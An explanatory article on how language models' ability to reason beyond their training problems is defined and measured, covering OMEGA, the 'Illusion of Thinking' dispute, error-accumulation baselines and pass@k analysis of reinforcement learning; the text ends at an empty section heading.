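# Extrapolative reasoning in language models: how it is measured and what it means for safe deployment in new domains

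## What it means to reason beyond the training problems

Extrapolative reasoning is a language model's ability to solve problems that are harder than the ones it was trained on, or different in kind. Researchers have studied this ability in neural networks since at least the early 1990s, with mostly discouraging results. It became a practical concern around 2024, when developers began to release models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. People now use these models on unsolved problems and in fields they were not specifically trained for.

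A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate examples that each contain a question, an expert's worked reasoning and the final answer. Then, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model tries a problem, an automatic check accepts or rejects its answer, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes RLVR as strengthening any reasoning that yields a correct answer, including bad reasoning that reached it by chance. Researchers studying one stage use "base model"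 to mean the model as it was before that stage.

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. According to *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), a typical trace has a marked-off thinking section, then a summary, then the final answer. Traces can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and tokens cost money, so developers set a token budget, a limit on how much text the model may produce on one problem.

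A model's training distribution is the range of problems, subjects and difficulties in its training data, and how often each appears. A problem inside that range is in-distribution, and one outside it is out-of-distribution. Frequency matters because a subject that fills one page in ten million is barely in-distribution.

### The senses of extrapolation

For a long time, "extrapolation" mostly meant handling greater length. Bueno, Gemmell and colleagues (2022), in *Induced Natural Language Rationales and Interleaved Markup Tokens Enable Extrapolation*, used the word for predictions on sequences longer than the training examples. They fine-tuned T5, a general-purpose language model, on 100,000 additions of numbers with two to five digits. It added five-digit numbers perfectly but failed on numbers with more than six digits. A version of GPT-3 did better. Given five worked examples using numbers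 of up to five digits, with explanations and position markers, it got about 60% of fourteen-digit additions right.

Counting reasoning steps is a more useful measure than counting digits. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) generate word problems from a graph of quantities that depend on one another, and they set the difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations. They pretrain a small model on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then test it on problems with 11 to 14 and with 15 to 20. Solving problems that need more steps than any in training is called depth extrapolation.

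The same graph can describe animals in a zoo or teachers in a school without changing the arithmetic. A model that solves the school version after training almost entirely on zoo problems shows breadth transfer, which means using known reasoning steps in an unfamiliar subject or wording. This is about the easiest form of breadth transfer, because real subjects also differ in their facts and in how reasoning about them can go wrong.

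A model may also have to combine skills it learned separately. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) illustrates this with translation. Suppose a model has learned to translate English to French and French to German, but has never seen an English sentence paired with a German one. It can still translate English to German by writing out the French as an intermediate step, so that each step is in-distribution even though the task as a whole is not.

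Finding a new method or concept takes more than combining old ones. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained models the size of GPT-2 (124 million parameters, tiny by current standards) on single-digit arithmetic in which zero never appeared as a quantity, though the symbol did appear in answers such as 10. The models could not work with zero at test time, but they could work with other digits withheld in the same way, so the problem was specific to zero. Tens or hundreds of examples with zero fixed much of the failure, and models already trained on ordinary English needed about half as many. The mathematics benchmark OMEGA tests three kinds of extrapolation: harder problems of a familiar type, combined skills and new methods.

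The remaining sense concerns thinking time. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, define it formally. Let H_train be the token budget in training, H_test a larger budget at test time, and TestPerf(π) the average accuracy of a model π on a set of test problems. The model extrapolates when

TestPerf(π) at H_test > TestPerf(π) at H_train.

A 4-billion-parameter model trained with a budget of 16,000 tokens improved from 40% to nearly 70% on a mathematics competition when it was allowed 512,000. The model repeatedly summarised its trace and continued from the summary. The inequality holds whenever extra time helps, even if the problems are no harder than the training problems.

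### Why a claim needs a stated range

Geometry seems to offer a single definition of extrapolation. If each input is a point in space, the convex hull of the training points is the smallest convex shape that contains them. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A prediction for an input inside the hull counts as interpolation, and a prediction for an input outside it counts as extrapolation.

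*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows the problem with defining extrapolation as falling outside the convex hull of the training data. It starts from a theorem about N random points in a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new random point falls inside their convex hull tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. At 100 dimensions, this threshold is about 11 trillion points. A small greyscale image of a handwritten digit has 784 dimensions, one for each pixel, which raises the threshold to around 10^115.

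Balestriero and colleagues also ran the test on the numbers a trained network computes internally from each image, rather than on raw pixels. With 10 of those numbers per image, at least 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 30, the share was 14% for handwritten digits and about 1% or less for two sets of photographs. Image classifiers still do well on such test sets, so by the hull definition practically every success of machine learning is extrapolation, and the term does not distinguish one success from another. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had made a similar observation a year earlier, that in high dimensions a model has to extrapolate even when the test data come from the same source as the training data.

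Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that this measures the wrong space. If training points lie along a curved arc, a new point on the arc between two neighbours falls off the straight line joining them, and so outside their hull, although in any useful sense it is in between. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the internal values of several image classifiers and found that eight values per image, sometimes four, were enough to preserve accuracy. Most test images did lie inside the hull in that compressed space, but being inside it was still a poor predictor of whether the network would be right. Closeness to particular training examples was a better one. The two papers disagree about whether to call what neural networks do interpolation or extrapolation, but both reject the hull as a guide to performance.

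Both also dealt with images, but the logic carries over to text. Almost any paragraph-long question is a string that nobody has written before, so "new to the model" is too weak a condition to be interesting. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) defines extrapolation using distance from the training data. The definition measures the worst performance that any model fitting the training data perfectly can have on a sequence within distance δ of that data. This worst case cannot improve as δ grows, so we can't say whether a model extrapolates without specifying a distance.

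They also have to say in what respect a problem goes beyond training. The translation example is in-distribution if we count steps and out-of-distribution if we count whole tasks. In the GPT-3 addition experiment, five digits was the limit in the prompt, but the pretraining text very probably contained longer sums. The result therefore shows extrapolation from the examples, but not necessarily beyond the model's training. The inequality of Wu and colleagues would hold even if a model cut off at 16,000 tokens merely finished its sentence at 16,100. An informative claim includes the measure and both ranges, as in "pretrained on 2 to 10 operations, tested on 15 to 20".

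### Three accounts of what the models do

People who accept all these definitions still expect different results from a model on a harder problem, because they disagree about what the model is doing.

One view, which Emily Bender and colleagues named "stochastic parrots" in 2021, is that models recombine patterns from their training text. Others have since used the term much more broadly. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) argues against the strong form of this view, that statistics of which tokens occur together, along with surface patterns such as those of syntax, ultimately explain everything a model does. The best-known recent experiment supporting the sceptical view is in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025). They trained models from scratch on strings of letters with two operations: replacing each letter with the one 13 places along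 in the alphabet, and moving the first letter to the end. The models learned three of the four possible sequences of two operations and were then tested on the fourth. Accuracy was 100% on the familiar sequences but 0.01% on the new one, where the models got the intermediate step right and the final answer wrong. In another run, the models gave correct answers after incorrect reasoning steps, because the two operations give the same result in either order.

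If this account is right, accuracy should fall as problems move away from the training examples, regardless of their difficulty, and the reasoning trace should stay fluent even as it goes wrong. Zhao and colleagues also support the account with a theorem. If B is the largest possible error and Δ measures how far the test distribution is from the training distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, then expected test error is at most the training error plus 2BΔ plus a small sampling term. This is weaker support than it seems, because an upper bound allows failure far from the training data but does not predict it. Once Δ reaches one half, the bound is at least B, so it no longer rules out any error.

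Recombination can also succeed on problems longer than those in training. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) consider tasks in which the next token depends only on the last few. A trace is then a path through a network of short contexts, and a model that has learned every link can chain the links in orders it has never seen. They prove that short paths can cover all the links even where the longest path is many times longer. In their experiments, models trained on as little as one path in 100 billion could reproduce more than 95% of all the paths. Depth extrapolation is therefore easy on such tasks and does not refute the pattern account.

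It is less clear why the letter-string models did so badly. The main reason may be that three pairs of operations provide very little variety. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports a test that reversed the associations between words and roles that held in training. Models that had learned from a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules failed the test when those associations had been fully consistent in training, while models with a larger vocabulary passed.

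In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) defend a middle position they call "context-directed extrapolation". They argue that a model extrapolates from priors, the expectations it absorbed from training data, and that the prompt determines which priors it uses. In a base model, which has only been pretrained, worked examples in the prompt determine this. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", such a model answers 12 because it has picked up from the examples that it should add one to each sum. After instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests and good responses, a plain request can determine the priors without worked examples.

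Bonial and colleagues borrow a scale from educational psychology that runs from Remember through Understand to Apply, where Apply means using earlier knowledge to solve a new problem. They place language models at Understand. They predict that models will perform erratically on Apply-level tests wherever the relevant priors are weak or ambiguous, even if they do well on easier tests. They also expect results to change more when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning than when an edit keeps the surface form but disturbs the cue for the right prior. That comparison is hard to run because the surface form is a large part of the cue. A model that kept up Apply-level performance when adversarial changes to the prompt ruled out its training priors would count against their view. Their claims cover text-only models and exclude agents and systems with tools. In practice, outsiders seldom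 know what a large model's training data contained, and without that knowledge one can attribute almost any success to a strong prior and any failure to a weak one.

The third view is that the models reason with general methods that do not depend on how familiar the problem looks. If so, accuracy should depend on the difficulty of the problem and the time available, and unusual wording or an obscure subject should lower it only slightly. Accuracy should still fall as the number of steps grows. Liang and colleagues prove that the error on a composed task is at most the sum of the errors on its steps, times a factor that does not grow with the number of steps, and they construct cases in which the errors do add up. A model that understands every step but has an independent 1% chance of a fatal slip at each one gets 82% of 20-step problems right and 37% of 100-step problems. A drop in accuracy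 on longer problems is therefore not, by itself, evidence for the pattern account. It also matters whether accuracy falls when the wording changes but the number of steps stays the same.

Recent mathematics is the best evidence for general reasoning. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that a general-purpose model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The proof used tools that specialists in algebraic number theory knew well, but hardly anyone expected them to matter for this problem. In October, the company released results on 372 open problems, which took an average of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking each, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these results are full solutions and that 42% come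 with a complete machine-checked proof.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that models stop short of Apply, which Bonial and colleagues define as using what one has learned on a new, unseen problem. A model that solves an open problem cannot have memorised the solution, though it may have memorised the methods, and a defender of the pattern-matching account can fairly say that the unit-distance proof used old tools in a new setting. But human mathematicians often do the same, and *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people also handle everyday causal problems by matching patterns. The strong parrot hypothesis looks untenable for these models, but the mathematical results do not establish whether they reason generally or recombine what they have learned across a very wide range of problems.

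These results are even weaker evidence about other fields. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and it fully solved about 234 of them, roughly one in seventeen, in a subject where a computer can check an argument line by line. Someone who wants to use a model in toxicology or contract law has no such check and usually doesn't know how much of the field was in the model's training data.

That person, or the developer deciding whether to release the model, faces two safety questions. The first is what people could do with a more able model. OpenAI notes that keeping a complicated argument coherent and connecting distant areas of knowledge would also be useful in biology, materials science and medicine. The same abilities would be just as useful to someone with harmful aims. The second is whether the model will behave as intended in situations unlike those it was trained on. Developers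 train and test a model's behavior in a limited range of situations, and the model may be able to reason about problems well outside that range.

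## Building a test with harder problems than the training set

The most direct way to measure extrapolation is to control the training data. A researcher takes a family of problems graded by difficulty, trains a model on the easier ones and tests it on the harder ones. A mistake at almost any step can produce a drop in accuracy that looks like a failure to reason. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to six areas of mathematics, and the benchmark shows how the steps work and where they can go wrong.

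### From a complexity measure to a cutoff

Building such a test starts with a complexity measure, a number that should rise as problems get harder. OMEGA consists of 40 problem templates, which are questions with blanks. Each template has its own way of computing the complexity δ(θ), a positive whole number, from the values θ that fill the blanks. For finding the rank of a matrix, complexity is the number of rows, which rises from 3 at level 1 to 9 at level 5. For Zebra Logic, puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house, it is the larger of the number of people and the number of attributes, which rises from 2 to 6.

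The right measure of difficulty isn't always obvious. For the greatest common divisor of two numbers, OMEGA's main text uses the size of the answer, while its appendix uses the number of digits in the inputs. Two 25-digit numbers can have a greatest common divisor of 1, so the same problem can be easy by answer size but hard by digit length. Digit length is the better measure because Euclid's algorithm, the standard method, takes about two divisions per digit.

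A program then fills in the blanks and works out the answers. For counting problems it enumerates every case, and for one geometry template it uses image-processing software to count the polygons in a figure. Generating problems takes little effort, and a new batch is unlikely to be in any model's training data, but some of the problems may be useless as tests. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on four kinds of generated puzzle. The best score on one of them, Checkers Jumping, was 1.11%, and every puzzle the models solved already started in the goal position.

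The next step is to choose a cutoff δ₀. Problems with δ(θ) ≤ δ₀ go into training, and problems with δ(θ) > δ₀ go into the test. Sun and colleagues wanted the base model to solve some of the training problems, because reinforcement learning needs correct attempts to reward, but fewer than half, to leave room for improvement. They put the cutoff at level 2 and ran the main test at level 3. For Zebra Logic, this means training on puzzles with up to three people or attributes and testing on puzzles with four, which is a small increase. The pretraining data for the base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, may have included harder problems, so "out-of-distribution" here means only outside the reinforcement learning data.

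Before interpreting any score, the researcher has to check that the harder problems fit in the token budget. Sun and colleagues did this for one template, which asks in how many ways a set of letters can go into boxes of given sizes. They wrote a program to solve it, counted its steps and allowed 20 tokens per step, which gave estimates of about 3,600 tokens at level 3, 8,900 at level 4, 14,000 at level 5 and 21,000 at level 6. All of these fit in the leading models they tested, which can handle at least 128,000 tokens. But the model they trained had a budget of only 6,336 tokens. Level 3 problems, used in the main test, fit within that budget, but on this estimate the model would typically run out of tokens on a level 4 problem, which would be scored as a wrong answer.

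### How far accuracy should fall anyway

Because slips add up over a long solution, any drop in accuracy has to be compared with the drop that slips alone would cause. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. Mannem and colleagues give the chance of solving a problem with L steps as

P(success) = (1 − ε)^L ≈ e^(−εL).

A model with a 98% chance of getting each step right would solve 82% of ten-step problems and 67% of twenty-step problems. If it scores only 5% on the twenty-step problems, its success rate per step would have to be about 86% on them. That is seven times as many errors per step, and something about the longer problems must have caused the increase.

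Even when nobody has measured ε, the formula predicts that a model with accuracy A on problems of L₁ steps will have accuracy A^(L₂/L₁) on problems of L₂ steps.

How fast L grows matters a great deal. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length.

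| Disks | Moves | Expected accuracy at 99.9% per move | Expected accuracy at 99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | under 0.01% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | under 0.01% |

In a plot of the last column against the number of disks, accuracy would seem to collapse suddenly between five and eight disks, even though the slip rate never changes.

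Comparing results with this baseline can change how we interpret them. Mannem and colleagues trained a 60-million-parameter version of T5 on puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 and tested it on sizes 8 to 10. On Block World, where the player rearranges stacks of blocks, the model solved 97% of new puzzles of the trained sizes and 81% of the larger ones. The researchers took the gradual decline as a sign that it had learned the rule. But the larger puzzles take only 8.7 moves on average, compared with 5.9 for the smaller ones, so if the slip rate per move had stayed the same, the model would have solved about 96% of them. For accuracy to fall to 81%, the slip rate must have risen from about 0.5% to 2.4%. The model did apply the rule to larger puzzles, but less reliably than the raw scores suggest.

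GPT-2 did much worse on the same puzzle. It solved at most 25% at the trained sizes and none of the larger puzzles, where the formula predicts up to 13%. It mostly failed by getting stuck in loops at the trained sizes and by making illegal moves on the larger puzzles.

The baseline assumes that slips are independent and equally likely at every step, which is crude. Models sometimes correct their own mistakes, which raises accuracy above the baseline. Individual steps can also get harder, for instance when the numbers get longer, and that lowers accuracy even if the model follows the same method. A drop below the baseline is therefore a reason to look at the individual steps, but it does not by itself show that the model was only matching patterns.

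### OMEGA's three axes

OMEGA sorts harder problems into three groups, based on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's classification of creativity. Exploratory problems use the same method as the training problems but are more complex. For example, a model might train on counting the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon, then be tested on the same problem for a regular dodecagon, which has twelve sides.

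For each exploratory template, Sun and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 problems from levels 1 and 2. In *OMEGA*, a blog post about the same work, Dziri (2025) reports an average gain of 38 percentage points on new problems from the trained levels and 19 points on harder ones. Zebra Logic improved the most, starting at about 30% accuracy and gaining 61 points at the trained levels and 53 points on larger puzzles. Geometry started below 15% and gained 31 points at the trained levels but only 8 on harder problems.

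The greatest common divisor template hardly improved. Training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10%. Accuracy at level 5 was 3% without training and stayed there after training on levels 1 and 2 or on levels 1 to 4. The low score is unsurprising because level 5 numbers are about one and a half times as long as level 3 numbers, so a model that gets 10% at level 3 should get about 3% at level 5. But the difference in length doesn't explain why training on level 4 brought no gain at level 5. If the level 5 test had 100 problems, as the level 3 test did, 3% is three correct answers, and a small gain could easily have gone unnoticed.

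Compositional problems require the model to combine two skills it has practised separately. In one set of training problems, the model finds the greatest common divisor of two integers, such as 21385 and 2961, and in another it finds the roots of a polynomial. In the test, it must find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The answer is x² + 1, and finding it takes both factorising and the idea of a common divisor. Training brought no improvement on this combination, and gains on most others were around 6 points or less, although accuracy on the separate skills often exceeded 69%.

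Sun and colleagues conclude that the model masters skills without being able to combine them, but in one case the limit seems to have been weakness in one of the skills. After training, the model solved a little over 80% of problems about rotating polygons but only 22% of problems about patterns in strings of letters. If a combined problem needs both skills and success at each is independent, the expected accuracy is the product of the two, or about 18%. The model's accuracy on the combined problems rose from 5% to 20% with this training, which is about as high as could be expected. When the researchers trained the model on two unrelated skills instead, it scored 2% on the same problems. These tests had only 20 to 50 problems each, so differences of a few points mean little.

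Transformative problems look like the training problems but need a different method. In one training problem, the task is to count the paths across a 6-by-6 grid with scattered blocked cells, moving only right or up, and sorting the paths into cases works well. In the test problem, the grid is 10 by 10 and the blocked cells form a wall with one gap at the top. Every path has to go through the gap, so the only choice is where to step from the first column to the second, which gives ten paths. This shortcut saves a lot of work, but counting paths cell by cell also gives ten, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the shortcut.

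After training, the model still scored at or near 0% in most of the transformative settings. The one clear gain, of 10 points, came from variants easy enough to solve with the old method. Training on ordinary matrices raised the model's score on ordinary matrix rank problems by 56 points but lowered its score on the transformative ones by 30 points, from about 70%. One of these transformative problems uses a checkerboard of ones and zeros, which has rank 2 at any size above one row.

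### Leading models and their reasoning traces

Sun and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini, all leading models of early 2025, on 100 problems at each difficulty level. Accuracy started near 100% and fell towards zero as the level rose. Outsiders don't know what these models trained on, so there is no known cutoff between the difficulty of the training problems and that of the harder test problems. This part of the test therefore measures how accuracy depends on difficulty, not extrapolation.

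Dziri writes that two or three more reasoning steps can take accuracy from 80% to near zero, which suggests that the models have learned patterns at particular complexity levels rather than the underlying algorithms. That drop would be much larger than the baseline if each level added only one step, but a level can add many. In the letters-and-boxes template, the solving program needs about 55 times as many steps at level 6 as at level 1. A model with 95% accuracy at level 1 should therefore fall to about 6% at level 6 even if its error rate per step stays the same.

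DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, which Sun and colleagues labelled using o4-mini, offer more direct evidence. In about 38% of its wrong answers at level 1, the model had reached the right answer and then rejected it. On matrix rank, explicit calculation fell from about 65% of the tokens at level 1 to below 40% at level 7, and guesses about the answer made up much of the difference. The remaining calculations were more often correct than those at lower levels. Sun and colleagues infer that the problem comes partly from a tendency to avoid calculation, not only from arithmetic mistakes.

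That may be right, but the matrix analysis covers only traces that ended in a wrong answer. Wrong answers are rare at level 1 and common at the top levels, so the analysis compares unusual attempts at easy problems with typical attempts at hard ones. The amount of calculation could also rise while its share falls, if the traces get longer.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives more recent scores. On MATH, an older benchmark of competition problems, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 96.2, and four comparable open models scored between 92.6 and 96.7. On OMEGA, Olmo scored 53.4 and the others between 38.9 and 50.8, so OMEGA still separated models whose MATH scores were close together. But these are mid-sized models, and none is newer than December 2025. Models that have since solved open research problems would probably score far higher,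 and the near-zero results of early 2025 are a poor guide to them.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) started the best-known argument about a test of this kind by reporting that leading reasoning models failed completely once puzzles passed a certain size. The Apple researchers used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles, allowed up to 64,000 tokens and checked every move with a simulator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all five-disk puzzles, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote shorter reasoning traces, leaving much of the token limit unused. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. The paper suggested that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

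Lawsen (2025) blamed the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus. Each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write, so the full list of moves for N disks takes about 10(2^N − 1) tokens. The list takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, and the 13-disk list exceeds the token limit. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, but the scoring counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure.

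Lawsen meant the reply as satire, as a passage quoted in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) shows. Marcus dismissed it as an error-ridden joke in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. Its objections still need separate answers.

The objection about River Crossing was correct. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs and noted that the models mostly failed on puzzles with three or more. The three-pair puzzle takes 11 moves to solve.

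The token limit does not explain the Hanoi results. Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine disks, far below the limit, and argues that they stopped before they had to. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the models made wrong moves, typically around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within about the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time to keep each answer short. The model still had difficulty at around eight disks.

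A constant error rate does not explain the results either. A first error around move 40 implies an error rate of about 2.5% per move, and at that rate a model would solve only 46% of five-disk puzzles. The rate must have risen with the number of disks. Random choice of tokens wasn't the cause, because when Shojaee and colleagues switched it off in DeepSeek-R1, the model solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18% when it was on.

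Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in a few trials. Such programs are standard textbook material, so the result shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out for hundreds of moves. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools for that reason. For a model that will be deployed with a code tool, the score with the tool is more relevant.

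The models of early 2025 made real errors on long puzzles while still well within their token budgets, but results from four puzzles and one generation of models are not enough to establish a fundamental barrier.

### Labels that do not match the difficulty

The number of pairs is also a poor measure of complexity in River Crossing. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the test using only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 moves, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. A boat for four lets two pairs cross and one pair row back repeatedly, while a boat for three allows very few legal sequences of moves. A researcher who used the number of pairs as δ, trained on small puzzles and tested on large ones could have reported impressive extrapolation on test problems that were easier than the training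 problems.

Comparing different puzzles is even riskier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a 31-move Tower of Hanoi puzzle but not an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so they compare complexity only within a puzzle. Lawsen points to the number of choices at each move, which is tiny in the Tower of Hanoi and large in Blocks World. Mannem and colleagues add that puzzles differ in how much of the position a model must check to know whether a move is legal. In Blocks World the model must check the top of one stack, while in River Crossing it must check everyone on both banks. Mannem and colleagues' models scored 0% on River Crossing at every size, including the sizes used in training.

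A researcher can catch some of these problems before the test by checking whether accuracy falls steadily as δ increases within the training range. If it doesn't, scores on problems above the cutoff have no clear meaning.

### Training and test sets that are too alike

Many benchmarks have no cutoff at all, and their training and test problems come from the same pool. The danger then is a good score that hides a weakness. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, propose a check called the Oracle Performance Gap. They train one copy of a model on the training set and another on the test set itself, which is normally cheating, and compute

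OPG = (accuracy of the test-trained copy − accuracy of the normally trained copy) / accuracy of the test-trained copy.

After reinforcement learning on MATH, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 74.0% whether or not it had trained on the test problems, a gap of about zero. After supervised fine-tuning, the copy trained on the test problems scored 64.2% and the normal copy, trained on worked solutions, scored 42.0%, a gap of 35% relative to the higher score. Chen and colleagues argue that if seeing the test problems gives no advantage, success on unseen problems is weak evidence of generalisation. However, the feedback in reinforcement learning is only whether an answer was right, which gives the model little to memorise, and the training added only about five points to the base model's 68.8%. The gap might therefore be near zero even with a very different test set.

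Chen and colleagues' experiment with difficulty levels is more persuasive. They trained five models, each on a different difficulty level of MATH, and the models' average scores were almost identical, between 78.6% and 80.1%. But on level 5 problems, the other models scored on average 9.1 points below the one trained on that level, compared with 2.6 points on level 1. Some of that gap comes from memorisation, because each specialist was tested on problems it had trained on. Still, a single average would have hidden the gap, so they recommend reporting each level separately.

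They also measured how performance changes as problems become less similar in meaning to the training data. They trained the model on 2,000 closely related problems and tested it on five sets of 80, ordered by distance from the training data. Its advantage over the untrained model shrank from 7.25 points on the nearest set to 5 on the middle one, and on the farthest set it scored 2.5 points below the untrained model. The trend is steady, and a 3-billion-parameter model showed it too. But 2.5 points is two problems out of 80, so the evidence that narrow training hurts performance on distant problems is much weaker than the evidence that its benefit fades.

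In a final experiment, they changed a rule of mathematics and left the rest of the problem alone, for example by telling the model to add and subtract before multiplying and dividing. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and in the example they describe, the model ignored the new rule and applied the usual one. Extra length is unlikely to explain the drop, since changing a rule need not add any steps. Flawed problems are also an unlikely explanation, because reviewers who checked 50 of the altered problems judged only about 5% unsolvable and 7% ambiguous. The pattern-matching account predicts this sort of failure, at least for a small model of that generation, and a test that varied only the number of steps would have missed it.

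## Telling new ability from more reliable use of old ability

When a model does better on hard problems after reinforcement learning, it may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may just be solving on most attempts problems it used to solve on a few. Pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, rises in both cases, so a higher pass@1 on harder problems does not show that the model gained a new ability. Anyone planning to train a model further for a new field needs to know which has happened, because training that only makes existing solutions more reliable won't help with problems the model never solves.

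### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers try to separate the two cases by giving the model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers make n attempts, count the c correct ones and compute

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

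where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct one. With n = 10, c = 1 and k = 5, it is 126/252, so the estimate is 0.5. That makes sense, because the one correct attempt is equally likely to fall in either half of the ten. Putting c/n = 0.1 into the first formula would give 0.41, and on average this shortcut comes out too low. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

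Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k at large k. Suppose that, on a set of 100 problems, a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 80 problems on any attempt and never solves the other 20. Its pass@1 is 4% and its pass@128 is about 80%. After training, the model always solves 60 of those 80 problems and never solves the other 40 in the set, so it scores 60% on both measures. The two models' pass@k curves cross at about 27 attempts. A user who takes the first answer gets a correct one fifteen times as often from the trained model, but that model solves no new problems and can no longer solve 20 that the base model could. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) calls this pattern "pass@k inversion".

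A model that fails every one of a limited number of attempts at a problem may still be able to solve it. By a standard rule of thumb, zero successes in N attempts shows, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below about 3/N, which is 2.3% for 128 attempts. A model with a 2% success rate on a problem would fail all 128 attempts about 8% of the time, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000.

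An average over problems can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) avoids this by sorting problems into four groups: solved by both models, by only the trained model, by only the base model, or by neither. If the trained model solves ten new problems but no longer solves ten others, the pass@k curve stays flat, while the groups show both changes.

### Checking the steps as well as the answer

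A large k also gives a model many chances to be right by luck. If a model has a 1% chance of guessing the answer to each problem on each attempt, its pass@128 is 72% without any correct reasoning. On AIME, an American mathematics competition that many of these studies use, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right one time in a thousand. Guessing alone would then give a pass@1024 of 64%. Base models usually give more varied answers than models trained with reinforcement learning, so lucky guesses probably help the base model more in a comparison at large k.

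The strictest remedy is to check the reasoning itself. Zhang and colleagues can do this automatically because each of their word problems is built from a graph that records which quantities each step uses and what value it produces. A program turns the model's written solution back into a graph and compares the two. An attempt counts only if the final answer is correct and every required step uses the right quantities and gets the right value. Extra steps are allowed, but a valid solution that takes a different route could fail. The program also relies on the models writing every step in the fixed form they learned in pretraining, so the method would not work directly on a large model's free-form traces.

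The same check can be part of the training reward. Zhang and colleagues used

R = α·R_out + (1 − α)·R_pv,

where R_out is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and R_pv measures how many of the steps are correct. Compared with rewarding answers alone, including the steps raised pass@1 by 4 to 5 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations. It also reduced the number of answers that the model reached through invalid steps.

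### The case that training adds no new ability

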